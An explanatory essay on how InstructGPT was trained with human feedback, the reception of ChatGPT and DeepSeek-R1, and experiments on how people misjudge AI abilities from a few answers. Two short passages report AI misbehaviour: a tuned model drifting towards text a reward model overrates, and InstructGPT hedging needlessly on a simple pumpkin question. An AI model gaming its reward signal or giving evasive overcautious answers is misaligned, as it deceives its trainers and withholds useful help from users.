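GPT-3 was awkward to use because it continued text, and in written text an instruction is not always followed by an answer. When OpenAI's researchers asked it in French for a short story about a frog that travels to ancient Greece, it produced more story assignments. When they asked what a list in a piece of code was for, it offered four multiple-choice options. It answered the code question in about half of their attempts, so it often had the ability the user wanted but did not reliably show it.

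Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) at OpenAI tried to fix this in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. They called their models InstructGPT and trained them in three steps.

1. About 40 contractors wrote good answers to prompts. They had made up most of these prompts themselves, and the rest came from customers. The researchers trained GPT-3 further on these answers, with about 13,000 prompts in total. This is instruction tuning, and it makes an answer the likely continuation of a request.
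2. The contractors ranked between four and nine of the models' answers to the same prompt. The researchers used the rankings to train a separate network, the reward model, which gives any answer a numerical score.
3. The tuned model wrote answers to new prompts, the reward model scored them, and an algorithm adjusted the tuned model to make high-scoring answers more likely. This is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

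The reward model turns rankings into scores by treating each ranking as a set of contests between two answers. If answers A and B have scores r(A) and r(B), the model's estimate of the chance that a contractor prefers A is

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

Equal scores give 50%, and a lead of two points gives 88%. Training adjusts the scores to make the contractors' actual choices as probable as possible.

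In the third step, the tuned model can drift towards odd text that the reward model overrates, because the reward model only imitates human taste. To limit this, Ouyang and colleagues subtracted from the reward a penalty that grows as the model's answers become less like those it gave after the first step. They also mixed in some of GPT-3's original training text, because tuning on preferences alone had made the model worse at several standard tests.

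Steps one and three together used less than 2% as much computing power as GPT-3's training. Yet the contractors preferred the answers of a tuned model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. When both models had 175 billion parameters, they preferred the tuned one 85% of the time. The figure fell to 71% when the researchers gave GPT-3 a carefully written prompt with examples, which suggests that part of its apparent weakness came from users not knowing how to prompt it.

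The small model had not caught up in other ways. The same paper reports scores on standard tests, with a few examples in each prompt:

| Test | Small model before tuning | Small model after tuning | Original GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing a sensible ending (% right) | 55.0 | 55.9 | 79.1 |
| Reading questions, some with no answer (F1) | 58.9 | 58.3 | 69.8 |
| Reasoning about a passage (F1) | 25.4 | 23.9 | 35.3 |
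| French to English (BLEU) | 31.4 | 27.7 | 39.9 |

F1 and BLEU measure overlap with reference answers, and higher scores are better. Tuning left the small model's scores about the same or slightly worse, and far below GPT-3's. So a model's answers can seem much better without a comparable improvement on such tests. Someone who inferred from the small model's pleasant answers that it also translated better than GPT-3 would have been wrong.

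The improvement was also real. Open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57% of what customers asked for, while classification and question answering, which dominate standard tests, made up only about 18%. Customers who asked for a story were better off with a model that wrote one. On tasks where the answer should use only information in the prompt, the tuned models made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. Contractors who had produced none of the training data liked the tuned models about as much as those who had, so the models were not merely reproducing the quirks of the 40 people who produced it.

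The contractors also rewarded style, though. When asked what happens if someone fires a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, InstructGPT replied that nobody could predict the result accurately and listed the relevant factors. Ouyang and colleagues suspect that it hedged because they had told the contractors to reward humility. Such an answer sounds more careful than "the pumpkin explodes" but is less useful.

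### ChatGPT and its reception

On 30 November 2022 OpenAI released ChatGPT, a model with this kind of training that people could chat with on a free web page. Heaven reports in *The inside story of how ChatGPT was built* that OpenAI's staff saw it as a "research preview" of a more polished version of two-year-old technology. Liam Fedus, one of the company's scientists, said they had not wanted to oversell it as "a big fundamental advance", and nobody at the company was ready for the response.

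MIT Technology Review's *ChatGPT is everywhere. Here's where it came from* (2023) reports that some estimates gave ChatGPT 100 million users by January 2023, which would have made it the fastest-growing internet service ever. Cybernetic Forests' *What Was ChatGPT?* quotes The Guardian's suggestion that professors, programmers and journalists could all be out of a job within a few years. By late 2026, none of these occupations had disappeared.

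In January 2023 Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner and then chief AI scientist at Meta, told an online audience that "in terms of underlying techniques, ChatGPT is not particularly innovative". Futurism quotes him as calling it "nothing revolutionary" but "well put together". He added that Google, Meta and half a dozen start-ups had very similar models.

LeCun had an obvious interest in saying so. A few months earlier, Meta's chatbot, BlenderBot, had produced racist comments and fake news within days of its release. Popular Science's *Is ChatGPT groundbreaking?* reports his explanation that large companies could release such systems but chose not to. It agrees that they had more to lose from bad publicity than OpenAI did. Carpenter (2023), in *Meta’s A.I. chief says ChatGPT’s tech is ‘not particularly innovative.’*, says the headline reads like sour grapes and calls the remark "only half the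 story".

However, the remark was correct about the techniques. The transformer came from Google, and OpenAI had been tuning models with human feedback since before ChatGPT, as The Decoder pointed out at the time. Fedus's comment amounts to much the same judgement from inside the rival company.

LeCun also made the stronger claim that OpenAI was "not particularly advanced compared to the other labs, at all", as quoted in NYU Tandon's *ChatGPT is 'not particularly innovative,' and 'nothing revolutionary'*. This doesn't follow from the point about techniques, because two companies can know the same methods and still differ in how well they apply them. Iz Beltagy of the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory, told Quanta Magazine that ChatGPT had revealed "a huge gap between OpenAI and everybody else". Google reportedly declared a "code red" over the threat to its search business. But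 outsiders could not inspect Google's and Meta's unreleased models, so they had no good way to check LeCun's comparison.

Language researchers agreed that ChatGPT's methods were familiar, but it still upended their field. Beltagy recalled that many of the problems researchers had been working on disappeared in a day. A week after the release, someone at a leading conference asked whether it would be the last such conference. Tom McCoy of Yale said that researchers were used to a rival finishing a project first, but that ChatGPT had made entire types of research uninteresting or impractical for academics. Nazneen Rajani, who worked at the AI company Hugging Face, remembered her manager telling her that the company had dismissed part of its research team and that those who remained would have to work on building or tuning large models.

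Callison-Burch was better prepared for ChatGPT because GPT-3 had already shocked him in 2020. The size of the surprise evidently depended on which systems a person had used before. People who had followed GPT-3 and InstructGPT saw a modest improvement with a much better interface, while most of the public, like anyone who had last paid attention to GPT-2, saw several years of progress at once.

A minority of the researchers thought the field had overreacted. Anna Rogers of the IT University of Copenhagen said she was not worried, because language was not a solved problem. Emily Bender of the University of Washington, who had long argued that a model cannot learn meaning from text alone, called the shift to chatbots a dead end. In late 2023, Choi showed that the latest GPT models, which seemed good at multiplication, suddenly became very bad at it with three- or four-digit numbers. Their success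 with smaller numbers did not mean that they could multiply in general. Choi said some people reacted as if she had "hurt their baby", and those who did no experiments themselves asked whether she had done hers correctly.

### DeepSeek-R1

DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, released R1 on 20 January 2025. R1 is a reasoning model, which writes out a long series of intermediate steps before it answers. OpenAI had introduced o1, a model of the same kind, the previous September. DeepSeek built R1 by applying more reinforcement learning to V3, a general model it had released in December. This time the rewards came largely from answers that a program could check, such as the solution to a mathematics problem.

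On 27 January shares in Nvidia, which designs most of the chips that AI companies use for training, fell by about 17%. The company lost nearly $600 billion in market value, then the largest one-day loss by any company in American stock market history. Investors feared that if a Chinese company could nearly match the best American models for a few million dollars, AI companies would need far fewer chips.

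The figure behind this fear, about $5.6 million, came from DeepSeek's technical report on V3, which multiplied 2.788 million hours of chip time by an assumed rent of $2 an hour. It covered the official training of V3 but, as the report stated, left out earlier research and trial runs. It also left out salaries, the purchase price of the chips and the extra training that produced R1. The figure reasonably described one training run, but it was a poor measure of what another company would spend to do the same from scratch.

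DeepSeek had published the figure a month before the shares fell. The new factor in January was the large number of people who tried R1 and were impressed.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, an American competitor, responded within days in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*. He acknowledged that DeepSeek had come close to the best American models in some respects at lower cost, but he thought that V3 was the real engineering achievement and that R1 essentially reproduced o1. He called V3 "an expected point on an ongoing cost reduction curve".

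Data Center Dynamics quotes the main numbers in his argument. The cost of training a model of a given quality had been falling about fourfold a year. V3 was also worse than the leading American models by a factor of about two, so a model of its quality should need about half as much computing power. V3 could therefore cost an eighth as much as an American model from a year earlier and still be on trend.

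Suppose the American model cost $40 million to train. (Amodei put the cost of training Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Anthropic's own model, at a few tens of millions.) A year later an equally good model should cost $10 million, and one at V3's level $5 million, which is close to what DeepSeek reported. If V3 were in fact as good as the American model, it would be about five months ahead of the trend. If costs had been falling only twofold a year, V3 would be about ten months ahead, even after the deduction for quality. The conclusion therefore depends on two of Amodei's own estimates. Still, in none of these cases is V3 as large a break with the past as the share price implied.

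Some of Amodei's supporting evidence was weaker. In a passage that the programmer Willison quotes, Amodei compares V3 with the tenfold drop in the price of using a model between GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. But that price depends on profit margins and the cost of running a model, so it is not a direct guide to the cost of training one. According to PYMNTS's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*, he also wrote that DeepSeek's total spending was not so different from that of American laboratories, but he was judging a competitor's finances from outside.

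Amodei had mixed interests. Anthropic sells models that compete with DeepSeek's, which gave him a reason to play R1 down. He was also campaigning for tighter controls on exports of American chips to China. OODA Loop's *Anthropic's CEO says DeepSeek shows US export rules are working* notes that he had recently written an article in favour of them with Matt Pottinger, a former deputy national security adviser. Describing DeepSeek as good but still seven to ten months behind suited that campaign. Readers don't have to trust his motives, though, because the arithmetic is simple enough to redo with other numbers.

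There is a good case that R1 mattered even if it was on trend. Amodei thought it important that the first company to demonstrate the expected savings was Chinese. OpenAI had kept the details of o1 secret, but DeepSeek published R1's parameters and a description of the training method, so other groups could now study and copy a strong reasoning model. The organisers of ARC Prize, a competition based on reasoning puzzles, considered a sister model called R1-Zero more significant than R1, because DeepSeek had trained it to reason without first showing it worked examples written by people. Anyone who had used only free chatbots now saw a model reason at length for the first time, so R1 must have looked like a much bigger advance to them than to subscribers who had been using o1 for months.

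Investors seem to have misjudged what cheaper training meant for Nvidia. Companies may respond to it by buying fewer chips, or they may use the same budget to train larger models and serve more customers. Amodei argued at the time that R1 was not bad news for Nvidia, and the shares had recovered their losses by that summer.

### From old methods to small consequences

A system that uses known methods can still have large consequences. LeCun's famous remark didn't deny this, but he came closer to doing so in a tweet that month, quoted by Digital Trends, in which he wrote that language models were fine as writing assistants but not good as question answerers or search engines. He added that RLHF "merely mitigates the most frequent mistakes". The InstructGPT results support that last point, since the model still made things up 21% of the time, down from 41%. But people went on to use chatbots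 for answering questions and searching on an enormous scale despite the mistakes.

A similar inference had failed earlier. In 2017 McCoy's research team dismissed transformers as "a flash in the pan", he told Quanta Magazine. Ray Mooney of the University of Texas still thinks, as he did then, that the transformer is conceptually the wrong model for processing language. But he said he had not realised that a "very conceptually wrong model" could do amazing things with enough data.

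By 2026, successors to these systems were also writing code and helping with physics research. Gartner estimated that coding assistants had reached more than half of their target market, which suggests large effects on the programming profession. In physics, Andrew Strominger of Harvard and Alex Lupsasca chose a problem that a group of specialists had failed to solve but that was clear enough to give to an AI system. Neither expected it to succeed. Harvard Gazette (2026) reports that GPT-5.2 Pro, a version of ChatGPT, proposed an answer that allowed the work to progress, and that an internal OpenAI model eventually solved the whole problem.

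This is only one problem, and the physicists had picked it to suit the test. Lupsasca also works for OpenAI, which has an interest in such stories. But he had expected the model to stumble, so he underestimated the technology despite being an insider with recent experience of it.

A defender of the inference could reply that GPT-5.2 is not ChatGPT. Between 2022 and 2026 companies added the reasoning training behind o1 and R1, along with much else, and the physics result may owe more to those additions than to anything OpenAI had released in 2022. That is a fair objection to treating the result as a consequence of ChatGPT itself, but the inference still fails as a way to predict the future, because ChatGPT's success attracted much of the money and talent behind the additions. The upheaval among language researchers also came within weeks of ChatGPT's release, before any of the additions.

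The inference fails because a system's effects depend on things that have little to do with novelty, such as whether it does a given job well enough and whether ordinary people can use it. The inference would be more reasonable if the older systems had already been widely used, since people could then have observed their effects and expected more of the same. But the similar models that LeCun mentioned were mostly inside Google and Meta, so although their existence showed that the techniques were known, it was almost no evidence of what would happen when 100 million people could use them.

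The opposite inference, that unoriginal systems tend to have large consequences, would be just as bad. GPT-3, ChatGPT and R1 are famous because a lot happened after their release. Popular Science counted more than 300 other tools built on GPT-3 by early 2023. Most used the same technology as ChatGPT but had very little effect, and few people outside the industry could have named one. OpenAI had not yet built a successful business selling access to the model.

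Knowing that a method is old is more useful for predicting competition. If the techniques are public, other companies with enough money and skill can probably build something similar, as LeCun said. DeepSeek released a model comparable to o1 about four months after o1 appeared, and the Allen Institute for AI published a fully open language model in 2024. LeCun's remark would have been more useful to an investor as a warning that OpenAI's lead might not last than as a reason to ignore chatbots.

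## Experiments on how people judge an AI system from a few answers

### Brooks on performance and competence

Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who used to direct MIT's AI laboratory, argued in *The Seven Deadly Sins of Predicting the Future of AI* (2017) that people overrate new systems because, when they hear that a machine has performed a task, they assume it has the general competence they would expect of a person who had done the same. This assumption is usually right about people. For example, a tourist who gets clear directions from a stranger can reasonably ask the same stranger how to pay for the bus.

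Brooks thinks people go badly wrong when they infer a machine's wider abilities from its performance on one task, as they would with a person. He gave the example of a program that correctly labels a photograph as people playing Frisbee in a park. A person who could do that would also know roughly how far a Frisbee flies, whether anyone can eat one, and whether a three-month-old baby can play. The image-labelling programs of 2017 could only produce more labels. *Mistaking Performance For Competence* (Brooks, 2015) made the same point about chess. Programs on ordinary laptops played better than any human ever had, but they couldn't explain why a type of move was good, so they could teach a person only by serving as an opponent.

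Chatbots can now answer the Frisbee questions, but the hypothesis is less dated than that example because it concerns how people judge AI systems. Brooks later restated it as a law in *Rodney Brooks' Three Laws of Artificial Intelligence*: when an AI system performs a task, observers immediately estimate its competence "in areas that seem related", and the estimate is usually "wildly overinflated". He applied this to language models, which he said cannot reason at all. That claim is hard to reconcile with the physics problem that OpenAI's models helped to solve in 2026, but his law could be true even if he was wrong about reasoning.

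According to the law, people judge machines by the rules they use for other people, and this makes them too optimistic. The first claim could be true even if the second is not always true. Brooks supported both with examples. Experiments published since 2023 support the first claim fairly well, but they have found that people underestimate machines as well as overestimate them.

### The human generalization function

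In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) defined a measurable "human generalization function", the rule by which a person who has seen a model's answer to one question revises the belief that the model will answer another correctly. They write it as b(x | x′, f), the probability a person gives to model f answering question x correctly after seeing its answer to question x′.

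This rule matters because people use it to decide which questions to give to the model. A benchmark fixes the mix of questions in advance. Let p(x) be the share of question x in that mix, and let t(x, f) be 1 if model f answers x correctly and 0 if it doesn't. The model's score is then

Σ p(x) · t(x, f)

Users choose their own mix, and what they have seen the model do affects the choice. Vafa and colleagues therefore replace p(x) with h(x | f), the share of question x among the questions that people delegate to model f:

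Σ h(x | f) · t(x, f)

A better model gets more questions right, but it may also tempt people to delegate the wrong ones.

Suppose a student has 90 exercises, with 30 each in arithmetic, single-variable calculus and multivariable calculus. Model A can do only arithmetic. The student notices this, gives it only the arithmetic exercises, and gets 30 right answers. Model B can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus, which people normally learn before multivariable calculus. The student sees it solve a multivariable problem, assumes it can do any mathematics, and gives it all 90 exercises. Model B gets 60 of them right, or 67%, compared with 100% for Model A, even though it can answer everything Model A can and more.

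The percentages leave out the 30 multivariable exercises that B solved and A never received. If a right answer earns one point and a wrong one loses c points, A scores 30 and B scores 60 − 30c. B is therefore the better tool unless a mistake does more harm than a correct answer does good, which is often the case with medical advice but may not be with homework that somebody will check.

Vafa and colleagues also prove that if one model can answer everything another can, and neither gets everything right or everything wrong, there is always some pattern of delegation under which the weaker model performs better. The proof establishes only that such a pattern exists, so they needed evidence about how people actually generalize.

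Vafa and colleagues recruited participants through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Each participant saw a question and estimated the chance that a language model would answer it correctly. The participant then saw how a model had answered a different question, and could revise the estimate. They collected 18,972 of these judgements. The questions came from 79 tasks in two standard benchmarks and ranged from law and literature to logic puzzles.

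For most random pairs of questions, the answer to one did not change people's estimates for the other. The researchers therefore trained BERT, a small language model from 2018, to predict which pairs would change people's estimates, and showed participants more of those. The changes were fairly predictable. Given one pair that changed most people's estimates and one that didn't, BERT correctly distinguished them about 81% of the time. A formula based only on whether the AI system's answer had been correct did so 60% of the time.

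BERT's predictions also suggest how people generalize from a model's answers. People are unlikely to change their minds about a model's arithmetic after it answers a question about a television sitcom. They are more likely to revise an estimate after a wrong answer (46% of the time) than after a right one (32%). A correct answer to an easy question about colours will probably not change their opinion of a model's chemistry, but a wrong answer may well change it. So people generalize from a success to areas that seem related, as in Brooks's law, rather than to general intelligence, and they treat a failure on something easy as a bad sign.

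These inferences can be wrong even when they seem safe. Llama-2, a model from Meta, correctly tracked which player was in which position in a puzzle about a football team, but got an almost identical puzzle wrong. Survey participants who saw the correct answer had become more confident that the model would solve the other puzzle.

### Did better models mislead people more?

Vafa and colleagues then compared people's beliefs with the performance of eight real models. For each pair of questions, let b be the belief about the second question after seeing the first answered, and let y be 1 if the model really got the second question right and 0 if it didn't. The beliefs earn

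y · b + α · (1 − y) · (1 − b)

which rewards confidence in right answers and doubt about wrong ones. The researchers average this over many pairs and scale it so that perfect beliefs would score 1. The weight α is the cost of using a wrong answer, relative to the benefit of using a right one. Someone with that trade-off should delegate a question only if b is at least α / (1 + α). With α = 1 the threshold is 50%, and with α = 99 it is 99%.

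Four of the eight models show the pattern:

| Threshold | Alpaca (7 billion parameters) | Llama-2 (70 billion) | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.466 | 0.512 | 0.528 | 0.569 |
| 90% | 0.397 | 0.393 | 0.397 | 0.408 |
| 95% | 0.393 | 0.384 | 0.386 | 0.386 |
| 99% | 0.392 | 0.381 | 0.382 | 0.379 |

GPT-4 had the best score of all eight models at the 50% threshold but the worst at 99%, where the small, weak Alpaca had the best. Vafa and colleagues conclude that larger models can create false confidence, so people may get worse results from a more capable model when mistakes have serious consequences.

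The evidence for this reversal is thin. At 99%, the best and worst models differed by only 0.013 in a sample of 500 question pairs, and GPT-4 was still ahead at 90%. The beliefs are also BERT's estimates of what people would think, based on a survey that named no models. Nobody in the study had to decide whether to use GPT-4. All eight models are now old, and people who have used chatbots for years may generalize differently than the participants did.

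The score also measures something narrower than success on delegated questions. At the 99% threshold, wrong answers carry so much weight that the score is almost entirely the average doubt, 1 − b, about the questions a model got wrong. For any model, a score near 0.38 therefore means that people would have given those questions, on average, a little over a 60% chance of success. Making fewer mistakes barely improves the score, because the scaling divides by the number of mistakes. GPT-4's mistakes were about as hard to foresee as those of much weaker models. But the scores don't show that a careful user would have been better off with Alpaca, because GPT-4 may still have made far fewer mistakes in total.

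### Projecting human difficulty onto machines

In *Human Learning about AI*, Dreyfuss and Raux (2025) theorize that people's inferences about AI come from what the paper terms human projection, the assumption that whatever is difficult for a person is difficult for a machine.

The theory has two assumptions. One is that people place everyone's ability in a subject on a single scale, as a school exam does, so that an abler person has a better chance on every task. The other is that people judge how hard a task is for an AI system partly by how hard it is for humans:

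perceived difficulty = λ · (difficulty for humans) + (1 − λ) · (difficulty for AI)

Here λ is the degree to which people project their own difficulties onto the machine. When λ is 0, they judge the machine's difficulties accurately, and when λ is 1, they assume its difficulties are the same as their own.

A teacher with a new pupil shows what follows from the single scale. She thinks the pupil is equally likely to be strong or weak. In her experience, strong pupils solve 99% of easy problems and 60% of hard ones, while weak pupils solve 80% and 10%. She watches the pupil try one problem and updates by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence:

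| What she sees | Chance that the pupil is strong |
|---|---|
| Hard problem solved | 86% |
| Easy problem solved | 55% |
| Hard problem failed | 31% |
| Easy problem failed | 5% |

Her reasoning is sound for pupils, because solving a hard problem is strong evidence of ability and failing an easy one is strong evidence against it. But if a machine fails easy and hard problems equally often, she will react far too strongly when it fails an easy one, because that failure is no worse a sign than failing a hard one.

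Dreyfuss and Raux gave the August 2023 version of ChatGPT, based on GPT-3.5, 414 multiple-choice mathematics problems from an international test for pupils between fourth grade and the end of high school. They defined a problem's human difficulty as the percentage of adults recruited online who got it wrong. ChatGPT answered 82% correctly, better than the average adult, but it failed roughly a fifth of the problems at every level of human difficulty.

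In their first experiment, 911 participants estimated ChatGPT's chance of solving various problems, and 222 others did the same for a randomly chosen person. Neither group knew about the other. Participants tried each problem themselves first, and accurate predictions earned them a small bonus. On average, they gave ChatGPT about a 90% chance on the easiest problems and 65% on the hardest. Its real success rate was about 80% on both, so people overestimated it on easy problems and underestimated it on hard ones. The estimates for a randomly chosen person fell from 85% on the easiest problems to 30% on the hardest.

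Projection can therefore produce both hype and dismissal. People who see a system solve a hard problem will trust it with easy ones that it may fail, and people who see it make a childish error will refuse to use it for hard problems that it would probably solve. Dreyfuss and Raux mention that ChatGPT passed an exam from a business school course but failed to count the r's in "strawberry". Two people who had each heard a different one of these facts could reason in the same way and still disagree completely about ChatGPT.

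As problems got harder, estimates for ChatGPT fell only half as steeply as estimates for people. This could mean that participants projected only partly, or that they thought of ChatGPT as a very able person who could manage even hard problems. To distinguish these explanations, Dreyfuss and Raux looked at the tenth of participants who were most optimistic about other people. These participants' estimates for people fell almost exactly as fast as the estimates for ChatGPT. The gap therefore seems to come at least partly from a belief that machines are better at mathematics.

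The same experiment tested how people react to evidence. In the ChatGPT version, about 800 participants estimated its chance of solving a hard problem, saw how it had done on a different one, and could then change their estimate. A success raised their confidence more if the problem was hard for humans, and a failure lowered it more if the problem was easy for humans. Based on the measured slopes, success on a very hard problem would raise confidence by about 13 percentage points more than success on a very easy one. For failures, the difference would be only about 5 points.

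Projection may not explain all of the larger figure. Participants were always predicting performance on a hard problem, so a success on another hard problem was also more similar to what they were predicting, and they may have reasoned directly from one to the other. Dreyfuss and Raux acknowledge this possibility. Such reasoning would exaggerate the effect for successes and hide part of it for failures.

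One could also object to calling the estimates a mistake. Dreyfuss and Raux compare them with those of someone who expects ChatGPT's success to be unrelated to human difficulty. That expectation was correct for this model on these problems, but participants had no way of knowing it, and a hard problem often has more steps in which any solver can go wrong. Someone who knows little about language models may reasonably start by assuming that problems that are harder for people are also harder for the model. Dreyfuss and Raux largely accept this. They describe projection as what people fall back on when they lack information, and they do not claim that newer systems show the same flat pattern. It would be more worrying if people kept the assumption after seeing evidence against it.

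### Sixty decisions and a final choice

To find out whether they do, Dreyfuss and Raux ran a second experiment with mathematics problems in two colours. People solved 78% of the blue problems, which were grade-school level, and 23% of the green ones, which were high-school level. The AI system solved 66% of each. Participants made 30 decisions for each colour about whether to give a problem to a person or to the AI, and after each one they saw whether their choice had succeeded. Finally, they chose whether a person or the AI would solve ten more problems of each colour.

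The best plan is to give blue problems to people and green ones to the AI, which yields 14.4 right answers out of 20 on average. Giving everything to the AI yields 13.2, and giving everything to people yields 10.1.

Before the experiment, Dreyfuss and Raux used their theory to predict that someone who projects completely and learns from long experience would never settle on the best plan. Such a person places people and the AI on a single scale of ability, so if the AI does better than people on green problems, they conclude that it must be better at blue problems too. Their only stable choices are to use the AI for everything or for nothing.

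Even when the AI was presented as human-like, with the name Morgan and answers that appeared as if someone were typing them, 55% of participants chose the best plan and 34% gave everything to the AI. Complete projection therefore describes a minority at most. In a second group, where the researchers called the AI a "black box" and avoided any language that suggested a person, 73% chose the best plan and only 15% gave everything to the AI. ELIZA's users had already shown how readily people treat a program as a person. This result suggests that doing so also affects what they expect the program to be good at.

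These percentages come from only 117 people. An earlier sample of 309 also gave the AI everything less often when it was a black box, but they did not choose the best plan more often. Dreyfuss and Raux labelled the school levels clearly for the second sample because they think many participants in the first had not realised which colour was harder for people. This explanation is plausible, but the improvement in choosing the best plan is less certain than the fall in overuse. The black-box description also made people less confident in the AI from the start. Controlling for this left the effect on overuse almost unchanged.

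### Odd mistakes in parenting advice

Dreyfuss and Raux also tested projection outside mathematics, with a chatbot called Dewey that answers questions about pregnancy and young children on the website ParentData. Dewey sometimes misunderstands a question and answers a different one. If a parent asks which brand of car seat to buy, an answer about where in the car to install it is useless, but a person could have misheard the question that way. An answer about the best brand of baby food is equally useless and much stranger.

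The researchers collected pairs of real conversations in which Dewey had given two different unhelpful answers to the same question. Other parents had rated the two answers as equally useless but one as more reasonable than the other. In the experiment, 451 current and expectant parents saw the more reasonable answers and 454 saw the less reasonable ones.

Both groups lost confidence in Dewey, but the drop in expected performance was 80% larger, and the drop in trust 75% larger, among those who saw the unreasonable mistakes. When the researchers offered a link either to the chatbot or to articles on parenting, 49% of those who had seen reasonable mistakes chose the chatbot, compared with 39% of those who had seen unreasonable ones. Only 3.3% of the first group (about 15 people) and 1.3% of the second (about 6) went on to use it, so the result for real use is much weaker evidence than the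 result for the choice of link.

Dreyfuss and Raux regard the stronger reaction as an error, because parents rated most of Dewey's answers as highly useful. A strange mistake from a doctor would suggest serious incompetence, but a generally accurate chatbot can make one too. The argument is persuasive about people who gave up on Dewey altogether, but the two kinds of mistake may not deserve exactly the same reaction. Two equally useless answers can still differ as evidence about the next answer, for instance if chatbots that confuse car seats with baby food also tend to make more errors of other kinds.

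The experiment shows that people respond to how human a mistake looks, as well as to whether the answer helped. It also shows that projection can harm a product's reputation, which Brooks's law leaves out. A company that makes its chatbot seem more human may gain trust at first and lose more of it when the chatbot makes a mistake no person would make.

### Expecting abilities to rise together

Kelly, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI*, looked at a related assumption, that a machine good at one subject will be good at others. They had 203 online workers answer 16 sets of 12 trivia questions about art history, video games, cities and mathematics. After each set, participants estimated their own score and their partner's. Each participant's partner was either another person or an "AI system", which was really one of several language models chosen to be about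 as accurate in each subject as the human partners.

Some participants never learned any real scores. On average, they estimated that a human partner had beaten them by 0.8 questions per set and an AI partner by 3.0. When they thought they had done badly on a set, they lowered their estimate for a human partner but hardly changed it for an AI.

The other participants saw the real scores after each set. Kelly and colleagues used these participants' estimates to infer how strongly they expected skill in one subject to go with skill in another. Participants expected a much closer connection for AI partners than for human ones, although the real connections were similar for both. For instance, participants with a weak AI partner lowered their estimates in all four subjects by similar amounts after the first round, even though their estimates for mathematics and video games had already been too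 low.

Kelly and colleagues call this a "general intelligence" bias. It seems to conflict with Vafa and colleagues' finding that most answers don't affect beliefs about other questions. But participants in the trivia experiment saw the results of whole sets of questions, whereas one answer about a sitcom is little evidence of anything. Dreyfuss and Raux suggest that people may also generalize selectively because they think ability in mathematics goes with ability in physics more than with knowledge of literature. All three studies could be right if people start with some idea of which abilities belong together and group a machine's abilities more tightly than a person's.

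The trivia results also complicate Brooks's hypothesis. People expected a machine's ability to be more uniform across topics than a person's. If they judged machines exactly as they judge other people, they would have expected the same uniformity from both. People may borrow the idea of general ability from their experience of other people, but not their knowledge that an expert on art may know nothing about video games.

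### Whether experience corrects these beliefs

Feedback removed most of the undeserved advantage that participants in the trivia experiment gave AI partners over people. Participants adjusted their estimates quickly over the first four to six sets and slowly after that. By the end, they still rated the more accurate AI partners about 0.6 questions per set above equally accurate people, and the less accurate ones about 0.2 above. Among participants who got no feedback, the difference was 2.2.

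It was less effective at teaching people where the AI was strong and weak. After 16 sets, participants distinguished between subjects, and a statistical model with a separate ability for each subject fitted their estimates better than one with a single overall ability. But the estimates were too close to the AI's overall average, so people underrated the AI in its best subjects and overrated it in its worst. Similarly, in the experiment with blue and green problems, a third of those who worked with Morgan gave it every problem after 60 decisions, although people were clearly better at the blue ones.

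Both experiments made learning easier than usual, because participants found out immediately whether an answer was right and the system stayed the same throughout. Someone who asks a chatbot about tax law may never discover that it was wrong, and by the time they have learned its weaknesses, the company may have replaced it. But people now use chatbots for years and on subjects they know well, which gives them far more practice than an hour of trivia. Neither experiment can show which difference matters more.

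People also learn how good an AI is only at the tasks they delegate to it. In Dreyfuss and Raux's theory, never using the AI is always a stable choice, however good the AI is, because a person who doesn't use it sees nothing that would change a low opinion of it. The clerk who gave up on the expense-claims assistant is in this position, although the theory leaves out colleagues who might change her mind.

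Dreyfuss and Raux extend the theory to a technology that improves over time. They conclude that people who project will adopt it too late and then use it for too much. Suppose an office's staff solve 78% of easy problems and 23% of hard ones, an average of 50.5% if the two kinds are equally common. The manager thinks ability is a single quantity, so she compares averages. She tests an AI product that solves 48% of both kinds and rejects it, even though it solves about twice as many hard problems as her staff. The next version improves by five points to 53% on both kinds, and she gives it all the work, including the easy problems, on which her staff are still 25 points better.

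That prediction is still theoretical, because the AI in their experiment had a fixed success rate. If it is right, steady progress can lead to a sudden jump in adoption, as it did with the expense-claims assistant, but this time because people are mistaken about what the AI can do.

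## Measuring whether a new system broke the trend

If adoption can jump while the technology improves steadily, a rush of excited new users is weak evidence that progress has sped up. To find out whether it has, researchers pick a performance measure, work out how fast it had been rising, and see how far the new system lies above that trend.

### Years of progress at the old rate

A simple version of this test comes from AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation*. The group, which studies how AI might develop, used it to search the history of technology for sudden advances. Suppose somebody sets a record of y₀ on some measure, and t years later a new invention raises the record to y₁. If the record had been rising by r a year before that, the size of the discontinuity in years is

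(y₁ − y₀) / r − t

In the group's example, the last record, set five years ago, was 600 units, and the measure had been rising by two units a year. A new invention reaches 800. Extending the trend gives 610, so the excess is 190 units, or 95 years of progress at the old rate. If a measure tends to double rather than rise by a fixed amount, the same calculation works on its logarithm.

AI Impacts reports only discontinuities of at least ten years, and classes those of at least a hundred years as large. Because the formula subtracts the elapsed time, t, progress that only catches up with the trend doesn't count. If ships stop getting faster for a century and one new ship then makes up exactly the progress expected over that century, the discontinuity is zero, even though the jump in speed would look revolutionary to onlookers.

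Much of this depends on judgement. AI Impacts takes r as the average rate between two earlier data points instead of fitting a line through all of them, and a researcher decides where the relevant trend began. When progress seems to have sped up, the researchers start a new trend only after two fast advances in a row. If the earlier records are few or erratic, a point far from the line is unsurprising, so they call a discontinuity "robust" only when it clearly departs from an established trend. The result also depends on what is measured, since a new cotton gin might greatly increase the amount of cotton a worker can clean in a day without changing the number of injuries.

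AI Impacts went looking for dramatic cases, so its collection can't show how common discontinuities are. Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) argue in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* that large discontinuities are rare in any field where many people work hard on the same goal. Such a field splits into many smaller problems. Solving one seldom advances the field much, because the unsolved ones still hold it back, and researchers tend to find the easy improvements first. Shah and colleagues work at Google DeepMind, and their safety plans depend on the claim being roughly true, since a laboratory can prepare only for abilities it sees coming. But they can point out that AI Impacts had to search widely to find its examples.

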